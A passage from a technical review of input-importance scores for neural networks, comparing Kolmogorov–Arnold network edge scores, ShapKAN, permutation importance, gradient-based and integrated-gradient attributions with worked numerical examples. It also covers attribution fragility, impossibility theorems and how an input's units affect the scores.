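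*Interpretable Machine Learning for Thermoelectric Materials Design with Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks* (Fronzi, Stampfl and colleagues, 2025) uses coefficients to decide which edges to remove. The researchers trained KANs with 128 inputs and 16 hidden units to predict electronic properties of materials. They removed edges with coefficient magnitudes below 0.01 before converting the edge functions into formulas.

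The other two scores of Akazan and Mbingui start from the same edges but use the whole network. KAN-KO, short for knockout, sets all of an input's edge functions to zero, including the silu parts, and measures how much the loss rises. If the loss falls, the score is zero. KAN-SI, the sensitivity integral, is the average absolute slope of the network's output with respect to the input, multiplied by the input's standard deviation or interquartile range to remove the effect of units. It is therefore a gradient-based score that is easy to compute in a KAN.

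### A constant function can outrank a useful one

The B-spline basis functions sum to one at every point of the grid, so an edge function whose eight coefficients all equal 1 has the value 1 everywhere on the grid. This function does not depend on the input, but its KAN-L2 score is √8 ≈ 2.83.

A useful input can score less than this. On a grid with five intervals between −1 and 1, the spline for the straight line ψ(x) = x has coefficients −1.4, −1, −0.6, −0.2, 0.2, 0.6, 1 and 1.4, which give it a KAN-L2 score of 2.59.

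Suppose that a KAN with no hidden layer combines the two functions:

f = 1 + x2,

where the 1 comes from the constant edge function on x1. The inputs are uniform between −1 and 1, the target equals f exactly, and the edge functions have no silu part. The table gives each score before any rescaling to a total of 1.

| Score | x1 (no effect) | x2 |
|---|---|---|
| Average absolute output | 1 | 0.5 |
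| KAN-L1 | 8 | 6.4 |
| KAN-L2 | 2.83 | 2.59 |
| KAN-KO (rise in squared error) | 1 | 0.33 |
| KAN-SI (with standard deviation) | 0 | 0.58 |
| Standard deviation of the output | 0 | 0.58 |

The first four scores rank x1 first. KAN-KO makes this mistake even though it measures the network's actual error. Replacing the constant function of x1 with zero puts every prediction off by 1, while replacing the function of x2 with zero puts predictions off by x2, whose average square is only 0.33. If the constant were moved to a bias, replacing the function of x1 with zero would not increase the error.

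Even an edge function that isn't constant can have a large constant part. The prediction loss does little to prevent this, because a constant on one edge can offset a constant on another. The size penalty of Liu and colleagues does discourage it, but subtracting each function's average over the data before measuring the function is more direct. Cheon and colleagues centre their first-layer functions this way, which would turn a constant function into zero. Using the standard deviation has the same effect, since it measures only variation around the average.

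### Passing scores back from the output

*KAN 2.0* (2024), a follow-up to the original paper, replaced the size of an edge with a score that takes later layers into account. The reason it gives is that an edge with a large output contributes nothing if the rest of the network turns that output into zero. The new score starts at the output and works backwards:

1. Run a dataset through the network. Record the standard deviation of each edge function's output and of each unit's value.
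2. Give every output of the network a score of 1.
3. Score each edge that enters a unit: edge score = unit's score × (standard deviation of the edge's output ÷ standard deviation of the unit's value).
4. Score each unit in the layer before by adding up the scores of the edges that leave it. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the inputs have scores.

For a network with one hidden layer and one output, this becomes

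score of xj = Σk Ak × (Ekj ÷ Nk),

where Ekj is the standard deviation of ψkj(xj), Nk is the standard deviation of hidden unit k, and Ak is that unit's score. Ak is itself the standard deviation of gk(hk) divided by that of the output. The general formula printed in *KAN 2.0* has inconsistent indices: the edge's standard deviation lacks one of its three subscripts and carries the number of the wrong layer. Pham, Chhibber and Kinnunen (2026), in *Explainability by Design*, restate it with consistent indices, in a form that agrees with the steps above.

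In the network for exp(sin(πx1) + x2²), with inputs uniform between −1 and 1, the standard deviations are 0.71 and 0.30 for the two edge functions and 0.77 for the hidden unit. The hidden unit's score is 1 because its outgoing edge is the only one that enters the output. The input scores, which don't have to sum to 1, are therefore 0.71 ÷ 0.77 = 0.92 for x1 and 0.30 ÷ 0.77 = 0.39 for x2.

*KAN 2.0* compares the old and new scores on two functions. For exp(sin(πx1) + x2²), many first-layer edges had large outputs but led to hidden units whose outgoing edges were inactive. The old score marked these edges as important, while the new score left a much sparser network. The second function was

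y = (x1² + x2²)² + (x3² + x4²)².

All four inputs play the same role in this formula, so if they have the same distribution, they should receive the same score. The old score made x3 and x4 look more important than x1 and x2, while the new score was similar for all four.

The size of a hidden unit is arbitrary, which could explain the first result. If one hidden unit computes x1² + x2² and the other computes 2(x3² + x4²), the outgoing functions h² and h²/4 give the right output, but the first-layer functions of x3 and x4 are twice as large as those of x1 and x2. The new score divides each edge's standard deviation by that of its hidden unit, so the factor of 2 cancels. Every input contributes 0.71 of its hidden unit's standard deviation, and every hidden unit contributes 0.71 of the output's, so all four inputs score 0.5. The published test includes only one diagram for each function and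 score, but by this calculation the correction works for any such factor.

The same paper suggests using the new score to discard inputs. Its example is a function of 100 inputs between −1 and 1, in which the square of each input counts half as much as the one before:

y = x1² + x2²/2 + x3²/4 + ...

*Interpretability 4*, a tutorial for the pykan software library, plots the input scores for a network with 100 inputs because a diagram of the full network would be too crowded to read. In an exact network with independent, uniformly distributed inputs, the first five scores would be 0.87, 0.43, 0.22, 0.11 and 0.05. The other 95 inputs also affect the output, but together they account for only about 0.1 percent of its variance. If only the first five inputs have clearly higher scores after training, the software removes the other 95.

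Agreement with another method is weaker evidence for the score when the KAN has no hidden layers than when it has them. Pham and colleagues trained a KAN without hidden layers to identify which of 17 speech synthesis systems had produced a fake recording, using 50 estimated properties of the recording as inputs. They report that its KAN 2.0 scores were consistent with values from SHAP, a popular attribution method. But each output of this network, before its conversion to a probability, is an additive model. If the inputs are independent, SHAP assigns each input the value of its function minus that function's average. The function's standard deviation measures the typical size of these values, so the two methods should largely agree.

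### Different scores under similar names

Rigas, Papachristou and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable fault and severity classification for rolling element bearings using Kolmogorov-Arnold networks*, also work backwards from the output and cite *KAN 2.0* for the method. But they divide each edge's standard deviation by the sum of those of all edges entering the same unit, rather than by the unit's own standard deviation. This splits each unit's score completely among its incoming edges, so the input scores sum to 1 in a network with one output. In the example exp(sin(πx1) + x2²), x1 scores 0.70 and x2 scores 0.30, instead of 0.92 and 0.39.

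Rigas and colleagues use the scores to choose measurements for detecting faults in machines. They train networks with different penalties, keep the inputs whose scores exceed a threshold, and retrain with only those inputs. They then look for the penalty and threshold that give the best trade-off between accuracy and the number of inputs.

A physics paper, *Many-body mobility edges in one dimension revealed by efficient and interpretable feature-based learning with Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2026), describes the importance score in its KAN software differently, as the size of the gradient of the loss with respect to an edge function, averaged over the data. It reports scores that span several orders of magnitude in a network with four inputs and five hidden units. This score depends on the errors that remain after training. With squared error, a network that predicted every target perfectly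 would have a gradient of zero at every example, so all its edges would score zero. The meaning of "edge importance" in a KAN paper therefore depends on how the score was computed, as does the meaning of a percentage from Garson's algorithm.

### The scores can miss effects that cancel

The comparison of weight-based scores used a network that subtracts the hidden unit 3x1 − x2 from the hidden unit 3x1 + x2. This network is also a KAN if its edge functions are straight lines. Its output is 2x2, whatever the value of x1. Suppose the inputs are independent and each have variance 1. The KAN 2.0 score can then be computed in three steps.

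The edges from x1 have a standard deviation of 3, those from x2 have a standard deviation of 1, and each hidden unit has a standard deviation of √(9 + 1) = 3.16. The output, 2x2, has a standard deviation of 2.

Next, the edge from each hidden unit to the output has a standard deviation of 3.16, so each hidden unit scores 3.16 ÷ 2 = 1.58.

Finally, each input has one edge to each hidden unit:

score of x1 = 2 × 1.58 × (3 ÷ 3.16) = 3

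score of x2 = 2 × 1.58 × (1 ÷ 3.16) = 1.

The score for the useless input, x1, is three times the score for x2, the same ratio as the column norm gives. The score uses every layer, but it misses the cancellation because it uses only standard deviations, which are never negative. Rigas and colleagues' version gives x1 a score of 0.75 and x2 a score of 0.25, the same shares as Garson's algorithm. KAN-L1 and KAN-L2 also score x1 three times as high as x2 if both inputs use the same grid, because the coefficients of a line through zero are proportional to its slope.

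The two scores computed directly from the network's output, KAN-KO and KAN-SI, are correctly zero for x1 here. KAN-KO is zero because removing x1's edge functions doesn't change the output, and KAN-SI is zero because the output's slope with respect to x1 is zero everywhere. Of the scores in this section, only KAN-SI is zero for the useless input in both this example and the constant one.

Trained KANs can contain effects that cancel. *KAN 2.0* reports that a network trained on the product x1·x2 had learned the formula

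x1·x2 = ((x1 + x2)² − (x1 − x2)²) ÷ 4,

in which the squares of x1 and x2 appear twice and cancel. This does no harm to the ranking, because the formula treats both inputs alike, but it shows that training can find such solutions without help.

The standard deviations used to compute the KAN 2.0 score can reveal some cancellation. If the outputs of the edges entering a unit are uncorrelated, the squared ratios of their standard deviations to the unit's standard deviation sum to 1. A larger sum means that the edges offset each other overall. In the example with straight lines, the sum at the output is 1.58² + 1.58² = 5. This check detects only net cancellation. For the product formula, with inputs uniform between −1 and 1, the sum at the output is 0.7, even though part of each hidden unit's contribution cancels.

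### How the scores change with the data

A score based on standard deviations depends on the dataset as well as the network. For example, if both inputs to the additive model f = x1 + x2² are uniform between −1 and 1, the functions x1 and x2² have standard deviations of 0.58 and 0.30, so x1 ranks first. If the inputs are uniform between 0 and 1 instead, x1 varies half as much. The standard deviations are then 0.29 and 0.30, and x2 ranks slightly ahead.

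Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Shift-Invariant Attribute Scoring for Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks via Shapley Value*, regard this dependence as a defect. They note that pykan overwrites its stored values every time data passes through the network, so the scores are based on the most recent dataset. A researcher who trains a network on one population and tests it on another could get a different ranking from each.

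They proposed an alternative, ShapKAN, which scores hidden units using the Shapley value, a method from game theory for sharing a payoff among players. ShapKAN starts with no hidden units in a layer, adds them one at a time, and measures the change in the network's average output after each addition. A unit's score is its average change over all possible orders of adding the units. ShapKAN computes this exactly for layers with fewer than eight hidden units and samples random orders for wider layers.

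Fan and colleagues compared ShapKAN with the standard scores on four functions:

- x1·x2
- exp(J0(20x1) + x2²), where J0 is an oscillating curve called a Bessel function
- tanh(5(x1⁴ + x2⁴ + x3⁴ − 1))
- exp(sin(πx1) + x2²)

They trained KANs with five hidden units on 10,000 examples with inputs between −1 and 1. They then scored the hidden units on 2,000 test examples from each of three ranges: −1 to 1, −1 to 0, and 0 to 1. They repeated each experiment 50 times.

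The standard scores moved a great deal. The table shows the average scores of the first two hidden units for the function x1·x2.

| Test range | Standard, unit 1 | Standard, unit 2 | ShapKAN, unit 1 | ShapKAN, unit 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to 1 | 19% | 45% | 27% | 49% |
| −1 to 0 | 56% | 28% | 21% | 55% |
| 0 to 1 | 48% | 34% | 23% | 55% |

The most important hidden unit changed between ranges for three of the four functions when ranked by the standard score, but for none when ranked by ShapKAN. For the Bessel function, Fan and colleagues highlight a hidden unit whose standard score rose from 13 percent on the full range to 27 and 32 percent on the two halves.

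These percentages exaggerate the movement because the standard scores of the five hidden units add up to about 100 percent on the full range, but to between 132 and 175 percent on the half ranges. If they are rescaled to sum to 100 percent, the highlighted unit has 13 percent on the full range and 17 and 20 percent on the half ranges. Rescaling doesn't affect the changes in rank. ShapKAN's scores also moved, although the paper's title includes "shift-invariant". For the tanh function, the top hidden unit had 62 percent on the full range and 45 percent on the lower half.

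ShapKAN's greater stability doesn't necessarily make it more accurate. In these networks, the output is the sum of the outgoing edge functions, so adding a hidden unit changes the average output by the same amount whichever units are already present. The Shapley value of a unit is therefore the average of its outgoing edge function. A unit that adds 1 to half of the predictions and subtracts 1 from the other half would score zero, although it affects every prediction. A unit that adds the same nonzero constant to every prediction would get a nonzero score.

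Fan and colleagues also tested the scores by pruning the same number of low-scoring hidden units with each method and retraining the networks. Those pruned with ShapKAN had lower average test errors for all four functions. The difference was clear for x1·x2, where the error was 0.00031 with ShapKAN and 0.00055 with the standard method. For the other three functions, the difference was smaller than the standard method's variation between runs. For exp(sin(πx1) + x2²), for example, the errors were 0.612 and 0.619, with standard deviations of 0.012 and 0.015.

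The experiment did not measure scores for inputs. KAN 2.0 computes input scores from the scores of hidden units, so unstable hidden-unit scores could make the input ranking unstable, but errors at different hidden units could also average out.

Fan and colleagues deliberately leave the input layer out of their method. A hidden unit is easy to remove because the next layer can sum the remaining edges. For an input, however, Shapley methods usually estimate what the network would predict if the input's value were unknown. That prediction depends on which values are plausible given the other inputs, so estimating it requires a model of the inputs' joint distribution, which the network's edge functions don't provide. Fan and colleagues argue that, with such a model, the calculation is essentially the same as existing Shapley methods that work for any kind of network, and no longer uses the KAN's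 structure.

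## What do permutation and gradient-based scores measure?

Permutation importance and gradient-based scores work for any kind of network because they don't depend on how it stores its parameters. Permutation importance needs only the network's predictions and the targets, while gradient-based scores need only the slopes of the output with respect to the inputs. An input can score high on one and close to zero on the other.

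### How to compute permutation importance

Breiman introduced permutation importance in *Random Forests* (2001) for models made of many decision trees, but the same steps work for a neural network:

1. Calculate the model's average loss on a set of examples.
2. Shuffle the values of one input among the examples, leaving the targets and the other inputs in place.
3. Calculate the average loss again without retraining the model. The rise in loss is the input's score.
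4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with new shuffles, and average the results.
5. Do the same for every other input.

For example, suppose we test the model f = x on three examples, where x is −1, 0 and 1 and the target equals x. The model makes no errors at first. Swapping the values −1 and 1 puts two predictions off by 2, so the mean squared error rises to (4 + 0 + 4)/3 = 2.67. Swapping −1 and 0 raises it only to 0.67. The average over all six possible orders, including the original, is 1.33. With so few examples, a single shuffle can be far from the average.

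One can estimate reliance, as Fisher and colleagues define it, without random shuffling by giving each example the value from every other example in turn. In the example above, the average squared error is then 2 instead of 1.33, because no value replaces itself. With 1,000 examples, the two averages differ by only 0.1 percent, but using every pair takes 999,000 predictions for each input, compared with 1,000 for one shuffle.

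With 1,000 examples, 100 inputs and 10 shuffles of each input, permutation importance takes about a million predictions. This usually takes much less computation than training 100 new networks, each without one of the inputs.

### The choice of loss and data

Breiman's loss was the share of examples that the model classified wrongly. He illustrated the method with a model that predicted the party of each of 435 members of the US Congress from their votes on 16 issues. Shuffling the votes on one issue tripled the error. A model trained on that issue alone had an error of 4.3 percent, about the same as a model trained on all 16.

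According to the SAS manual *The HPFOREST Procedure*, Breiman and Cutler later found this loss too volatile when there are many inputs. They recommended the margin, which is the probability the model gives the correct class minus the highest probability it gives any other class. With two classes, if shuffling lowers the correct class's probability from 0.9 to 0.6, the example is still classified correctly, but its margin falls from 0.8 to 0.2.

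Breiman shuffled input values only in examples that the trees had not seen in training. This matters because a model can fit chance patterns in its training data. Suppose a least-squares linear regression assigns a coefficient of 0.2 to an input that has variance 1 and no real relation to the target. Shuffling this input in the training data raises the mean squared error by 0.08 on average, because the coefficient happens to fit those examples. On new examples, shuffling it makes no difference on average. The model's slope for this input is 0.2 on both sets of data, so a gradient-based score is the same in both cases.

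### The formula for a linear model

The formula for a correctly fitted linear model under squared error, 2 × coefficient² × variance, follows in a few steps. Suppose that the target is

y = β1x1 + ... + βdxd + ε,

where ε is random noise that averages zero whatever the inputs are, and that the model has learned the correct coefficients. Before shuffling, its error is ε. Replacing xj with a value xj′ from another example changes the error to

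ε + βj(xj − xj′).

The average square of this error has three parts: the average of ε², the average of βj²(xj − xj′)², and a cross term that averages zero. Since xj and xj′ are independent draws from the same distribution, their difference has an average square of 2 × Var(xj). The rise in squared error is therefore

permutation score of xj = 2 × βj² × Var(xj).

Noise affects the ratio that Fisher and colleagues use, but not this rise. A rise of 18 gives a ratio of 19 if the noise has variance 1, and 1.18 if it has variance 100. Without noise, the original error is zero and the ratio is undefined. Otherwise, the ratio ranks a model's inputs in the same order as the rise. The formula for the rise holds even if the inputs are correlated, although shuffling correlated inputs can be misleading for other reasons.

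If the model has a wrong coefficient b for an input that is independent of the others, the score becomes 2 × βj × b × Var(xj), which is negative when b and βj have opposite signs. Suppose the correct coefficient is 1, the learned one is −0.5 and the input has variance 1. Leaving out the noise, the squared error is 1.5² = 2.25 before shuffling and 1 + 0.25 = 1.25 afterwards. Shuffling reduces the error because the learned coefficient has the wrong sign, so a negative score doesn't mean that the model ignores the input.

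If a nonlinear model's only errors come from noise in the target, the permutation score for xj is the average squared change in the output when xj is replaced with its value from another example. If the inputs are also independent, this equals twice the output variance from varying xj alone, averaged over the values of the other inputs.

The score describes only one model, and equally accurate models may rely on different inputs. Fisher and colleagues therefore propose reporting the lowest and highest reliance on an input among all models of a given type that predict nearly as well as a reference model. They showed how to compute this range for linear models and some nonlinear ones, but described computing it for neural networks as an open problem.

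### Gradient-based scores

The simplest gradient-based scores average the slopes over a dataset, and others also use the input's value:

- mean absolute gradient = average of |∂f/∂xj|
- mean squared gradient = average of (∂f/∂xj)²
- gradient times input = xj × ∂f/∂xj
- integrated gradients = (xj − xj′) × average of ∂f/∂xj along the straight line from x′ to x

The first two are global scores. The other two describe a single prediction, but their absolute values can be averaged across predictions to rank the inputs. The mean squared gradients are the diagonal of the average gradient outer product (AGOP) matrix.

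One backward pass through the network gives the slopes for all of an example's inputs. With 1,000 examples and 100 inputs, the mean squared gradients take 1,000 backward passes, while permutation importance with 10 shuffles per input takes about a million predictions. Integrated gradients often needs between 20 and 100 backward passes per example, one for each point along the line.

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced integrated gradients, which compares the example x with a baseline x′, such as an all-black image. The scores sum to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness. If we move from x′ to x in tiny steps, the output changes at each step by the sum, over the inputs, of each input's slope times its change. An input's score is the total of its own terms across the steps, so the scores together add up to the whole change in output.

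For example, let f = x1·x2, with x1 = 2 and x2 = 3, so the output is 6. Gradient times input assigns 2 × 3 = 6 to x1 and 3 × 2 = 6 to x2, for a total of 12. Integrated gradients uses the average slope along the straight line from a baseline to the input. With a baseline of (0, 0), the slope for x1 rises evenly from 0 to 3, so its average is 1.5 and x1 receives 2 × 1.5 = 3. The average slope for x2 is 1, so x2 receives 3 × 1 = 3, and the total equals the output of 6.

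The baseline can change the ranking even for the same prediction. The two inputs tied with the first baseline. With a baseline of (1, 0), the output still changes from 0 to 6, but integrated gradients gives x1 a score of 1.5 and x2 a score of 4.5.

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* also requires that two networks computing the same function receive the same scores. Its example is a pair of networks that always agree:

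f = ReLU(ReLU(x1) − 1 − ReLU(x2))

g = ReLU(ReLU(x1 − 1) − ReLU(x2)).

At x1 = 3 and x2 = 1, both networks output 1, and integrated gradients with a baseline of zero gives 1.5 to x1 and −0.5 to x2 in each. DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, which pass scores back through the layers using their own rules, score the two networks differently. So a method can use every layer and still give scores that depend on how the network computes its function.

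### Saturation

A function saturates when it stops responding to further changes in an input. A standard example is

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x),

which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2, the slope is 0. *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (2021) points out that gradient times input is therefore also 0, although raising x from 0 to 2 changes the output from 0 to 1. This breaks a requirement that *Integrated Decision Gradients* (2023) sets out: if an example and its baseline differ in only one input and have different outputs, that input must receive a nonzero score.

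Integrated gradients satisfies the requirement. On the line from 0 to 2, the slope is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second. The average slope is 0.5, so the score is 2 × 0.5 = 1, the full change in output. Software estimates this average from a limited number of points. If the slope at the corner counts as zero, the score is 0.9 with 20 evenly spaced points ending at x = 2, and 0.98 with 100.

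The gradient at x = 2 is correctly 0, because small changes to x have no effect there. Integrated gradients instead compares the output at x = 2 with the output at x = 0.

Averaging gradients over a dataset doesn't always solve the problem. For example, f = ReLU(10x) − ReLU(10x − 1) rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 0.1, and is flat elsewhere. If half of the examples have x = −1 and half have x = 1, the slope is zero at every example, so both mean gradients are zero. But if the target equals f, shuffling x makes an average of half the predictions wrong by 1, so the permutation score is 0.5.

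### Steepness and the size of an effect

An input with steep slopes can also have hardly any effect on the error. Tansley, Massart and Cartis (2025), in *On the Neural Feature Ansatz for Deep Neural Networks*, use the function

f = cos(n²x1)/n + x2.

Suppose the target equals f, and x1 and x2 are independent and uniformly distributed, x1 between −π and π and x2 between −1 and 1. For n = 10, the first term is cos(100x1)/10. It completes 100 cycles over the range of x1 but never adds or subtracts more than 0.1.

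The slope with respect to x1 is −10·sin(100x1). Since sin² averages 1/2 over complete waves, the mean squared gradient for x1 is 100 × 1/2 = 50. The slope with respect to x2 is always 1, so its mean squared gradient is 1.

Permutation importance reverses this order. The variance of cos(100x1)/10 is 1/100 × 1/2 = 0.005, and doubling it gives a permutation score of 0.01 for x1. The variance of x2 is 1/3, so its permutation score is 0.67.

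| n | Mean squared gradient, x1 | Mean squared gradient, x2 | Permutation score, x1 | Permutation score, x2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 50 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.67 |
| 100 | 5,000 | 1 | 0.0001 | 0.67 |

The two scores rank the inputs differently in every row, and when n = 1, permutation importance puts x1 first. As n grows, the waves get steeper but smaller, so the gradient-based score for x1 rises while its permutation score falls.

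Differences in the inputs' spread don't explain the disagreement. For a linear model, multiplying the mean squared gradient by twice the input's variance gives exactly the permutation score. For x1 with n = 10, this calculation gives 329, while the permutation score is 0.01, because the calculation treats the slope as continuing in one direction over the whole range.

If an input is spread evenly over an interval of length L, the inputs are independent and the target equals f, the permutation score is at most 2(L/π)² times the mean squared gradient. A low mean squared gradient is therefore more informative than a high one, because it implies a low permutation score. In the example with n = 10, the limit is 0.81 for x2, close to its actual score of 0.67, but 400 for x1. The steep switch's score can exceed the limit because its inputs take only two values.

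Tansley and colleagues use the function to show that two models can make similar predictions and have very different gradients. When n = 10, a model that computes only x2 has a mean squared error of 0.005, but its slope with respect to x1 is always zero. Here, permutation importance is more useful for deciding which inputs are worth measuring, and the gradient is more useful for finding out whether small measurement errors in x1 could matter, since a shift of only 0.03 in x1 can change the output by as much as 0.2.

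### Disagreement on trained networks

Robinson, Harichurn and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Topological Features of Ẑ-invariants*, compared both kinds of score in a study of three-dimensional shapes. They trained networks to classify each shape from a long sequence of whole numbers computed from it. To interpret a classifier, they trained a second network to reproduce its outputs from ten known properties of the shape and its sequence, then ranked those properties.

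In one task, the classifier had to recognise homology spheres, the shapes whose matrix has a determinant of 1 or −1. The gradient-based score ranked the determinant first, but the top three properties by permutation importance were the spread of the matrix's eigenvalues, the largest eigenvalue and the smallest eigenvalue. In another task, the classifier had to separate two types of homology sphere, and both scores gave the top rank to the average gap between the nonzero terms of the sequence.

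The gradient-based ranking isn't necessarily better just because the determinant defines the correct answer in the first task. The researchers think the classifier partly uses the eigenvalues as a substitute for the determinant. In addition, the rankings describe the second network, which explained only 57 percent of the variance in the classifier's outputs on held-out data in the first task and 73 percent in the other.

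Attribution methods also disagree with one another. Sarpong and Commey cite an experiment by Krishna and colleagues that compared six methods on four tasks. The median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation between them.

### Small changes can alter an explanation

Gradients can change sharply between nearly identical examples. In the cosine function with n = 10, the slope for x1 is 0 at x1 = 0, so x2 ranks first. At x1 = 0.016, the slope for x1 is −10, and x1 ranks first with a score ten times that of x2, although the output is only 0.1 lower.

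Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, tested this on an image classifier. They scored the pixels of 512 correctly classified images with simple gradients, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT. Randomly raising or lowering each pixel value by 8 left the predicted class unchanged. But with all three methods, on average, fewer than 30 percent of the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels stayed in the top 1,000.

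Changes designed to disrupt the scores had an even larger effect. The researchers searched for small changes that kept the predicted class the same but lowered the scores of the original top pixels or moved the highlighted area. In one image of a truck, they moved the highlighted area to a cloud above the truck. Integrated gradients was the hardest of the three methods to disrupt, which fits its use of slopes along a whole line instead of at a single point.

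Ghorbani and colleagues explain the effect with second derivatives. A small change δ in the inputs changes the slopes by about H·δ, where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the output. A linear model has H = 0, so its slopes never change. For a model f = g(w1x1 + ... + wdxd), where g is a curve, changing every input by a tiny amount in the worst direction changes each slope by a fraction proportional to |w1| + ... + |wd|. If the weights are equal in size and their squares sum to 1, this total is 10 for 100 inputs and 100 for 10,000 inputs. Models with many inputs, such as image classifiers, are therefore more vulnerable.

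This simple model doesn't fully explain the changes in ranking, because all its slopes change by the same fraction and keep their order. For the ranking to change, different parts of the network must respond differently, as when ReLU units with different weights switch on or off.

Ghorbani and colleagues stress that their results do not show that the methods are broken. The gradient correctly measures the network's slope before and after the change, but the slope itself varies. Their experiments also concern single images. A score averaged over thousands of examples, which they did not test, could be much more stable because individual shifts may cancel out.

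### The impossibility theorems

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) examines what users can infer about a network from attribution scores. Its main theorem applies to methods that are complete and linear, such as integrated gradients and SHAP. Linear means that in an additive model, each input's score depends only on that input's function.

Suppose a user wants to know whether raising an input slightly would raise or lower the prediction. The table shows three functions of one input, each with an output of 0 at x = 0 and 1 at x = 2. By completeness, all three must have a score of 1 at x = 2.

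| Function | Integrated gradients at x = 2, from 0 | Slope at x = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| x/2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 − ReLU(1 − x) | 1 | 0 |
| 2x − 3·ReLU(x − 1) | 1 | −1 |

Raising x from 2 raises the output of the first function, leaves the second unchanged and lowers the third, yet all three score 1. Integrated gradients gives the saturated function a nonzero score because it measures how the output changes between the baseline and the example. For the same reason, the score doesn't show how the output changes near the example.

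The theorem extends this to any pair of behaviours near an example, such as rising and falling. If a test that uses only the input's score guarantees a correct answer with probability p for rising functions, it can't guarantee a probability above 1 − p for falling ones. A user could do as well by guessing. The proof makes two assumptions:

- Some of the baseline lies outside the neighbourhood that the user is asking about. If the baseline is the training data, one example outside it is enough.
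- The type of model is flexible enough to combine the behaviour in question near the example with a piecewise linear function elsewhere. Sufficiently large ReLU networks can do this.

The proof keeps the function fixed near the example and changes it farther away until the score takes any desired value. Integrated gradients and SHAP satisfy completeness and linearity, but the theorem shows that these properties aren't enough to answer questions about local behaviour. Sarpong and Commey instead summarise the paper as showing that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements.

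The theorem is about the worst case, and training might rarely produce functions like that. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five tabular and three of images. They changed one input at a time by up to 10 percent of its range and checked whether the scores showed the direction of the effect or which inputs had large effects. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost all the tests. Plain gradients sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did clearly better than guessing on the images.

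The theorem does not cover plain gradients. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that plain gradients can always identify whether an input has an effect if the changes are small enough. The theorem also does not cover permutation importance, which measures average error over a dataset instead of dividing up one prediction.

Their suggested remedy is to define the question precisely and then query the model directly. Suppose that a user wants to know whether changing an input by up to δ can ever change the output by ε, and that the output never changes by more than L for each unit of input. Testing n random values detects such an effect with probability

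1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ.

With ε = 0.01, δ = 0.05 and L = 1, five queries are enough for a probability of 92 percent. The number of queries needed grows exponentially when several inputs can change together. For ten inputs, such as the pixels of a watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that a probability above 90 percent takes about 20,000 queries.

Taimeskhanov and Garreau later proved that the choice between some methods matters less when a model is close to linear. If a method is complete and linear, gives unused inputs a score of zero, and changes its scores only slightly when the model changes slightly, then each score must be close to the slope times the input's distance from the baseline. Their bound on the difference is proportional to both the number of inputs and the size of the second derivatives, so it can be too loose to be useful for a strongly curved network with many inputs.

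In *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous*, Schwenke and Atzmueller (2025) tested attribution methods on networks trained to compute logical formulas, where the relevant inputs are known. Every method they analysed missed some of the necessary information in at least one situation, and many gave irrelevant inputs scores above zero.

One score per input may not be enough to describe a function such as a logical OR. The function f = 1 − ReLU(1 − x1 − x2) outputs 1 if either input is 1, and 0 if both are 0. When both are 1, the slope with respect to each input is zero, while integrated gradients from (0, 0) gives each input a score of 0.5. Neither result shows that either input alone would have been enough for an output of 1. Integrated gradients gives the same scores at the same point for the average of the two inputs, f = (x1 + x2)/2, even though its output falls to 0.5 if one input is removed.

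## Can a first-layer score change while the network's predictions stay the same?

Many sets of weights produce exactly the same predictions, and an input's column norm can differ between them by any factor. Permutation importance is the same for all of them because it uses only predictions and targets. Gradients depend on the function instead of the weights, but they also depend on the inputs' units and on how the function behaves just outside the data.

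### Changing an input's units

Suppose a network with one hidden unit computes

f = ReLU(3x1 + x2),

where x1 is a length in metres. In millimetres, the same lengths are numbers 1,000 times as large, so the network makes the same predictions if the weight of x1 falls from 3 to 0.003. For a length of 2 metres and x2 = 1, both 3 × 2 + 1 and 0.003 × 2,000 + 1 equal 7.

The column norm of x1 falls from 3 to 0.003 while that of x2 stays at 1, so x1 drops from first place to last. Its connection weight falls by the same factor, and its share under Garson's algorithm falls from 75 to 0.3 percent. The gradient shrinks too, because an extra millimetre changes the output 1,000 times less than an extra metre. Permutation importance doesn't change, since shuffling moves the same lengths between the same examples. Gradient times input and integrated gradients don't change either, because the smaller slope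 multiplies a larger number. (For integrated gradients, the baseline must also be in millimetres.)

Training a new network on millimetres might not produce these weights, because weight decay penalises a weight of 3 much more than a weight of 0.003. Larsson (2025) notes in *The Choice of Normalization Influences Shrinkage in Regularized Regression* that models trained with such penalties are often sensitive to the scales of their inputs, so researchers usually put the inputs on a common scale first.

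The most familiar way to remove the effect of units is to standardise each input by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. If the lengths have a mean of 1.5 metres and a standard deviation of 0.5 metres, a length of 2 metres becomes (2 − 1.5)/0.5 = 1. In millimetres, it becomes (2,000 − 1,500)/500 = 1, so the network receives the same number in either unit. If the network is already trained, one can correct the scores by multiplying each column norm or gradient by the input's standard deviation. For x1, this gives 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 in metres and 0.003 × 500 = 1.5 in millimetres.

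### What standardising leaves unrepaired

Standardising removes the arbitrary choice of unit, but it is still a choice of scale, which can affect the ranking. Suppose f = x1 + x2, where both inputs are either 0 or 1. x1 equals 1 in half of the examples, and x2 equals 1 in one percent of them. Switching either input from 0 to 1 raises the output by 1. The standard deviation of such an input is √(p(1 − p)), where p is its share of ones, so it is 0.5 for x1 and about 0.1 for x2. These are also the weights after standardising, so x1 ranks first. If we instead scale every input to run from 0 to 1, both weights are 1 and the inputs tie.

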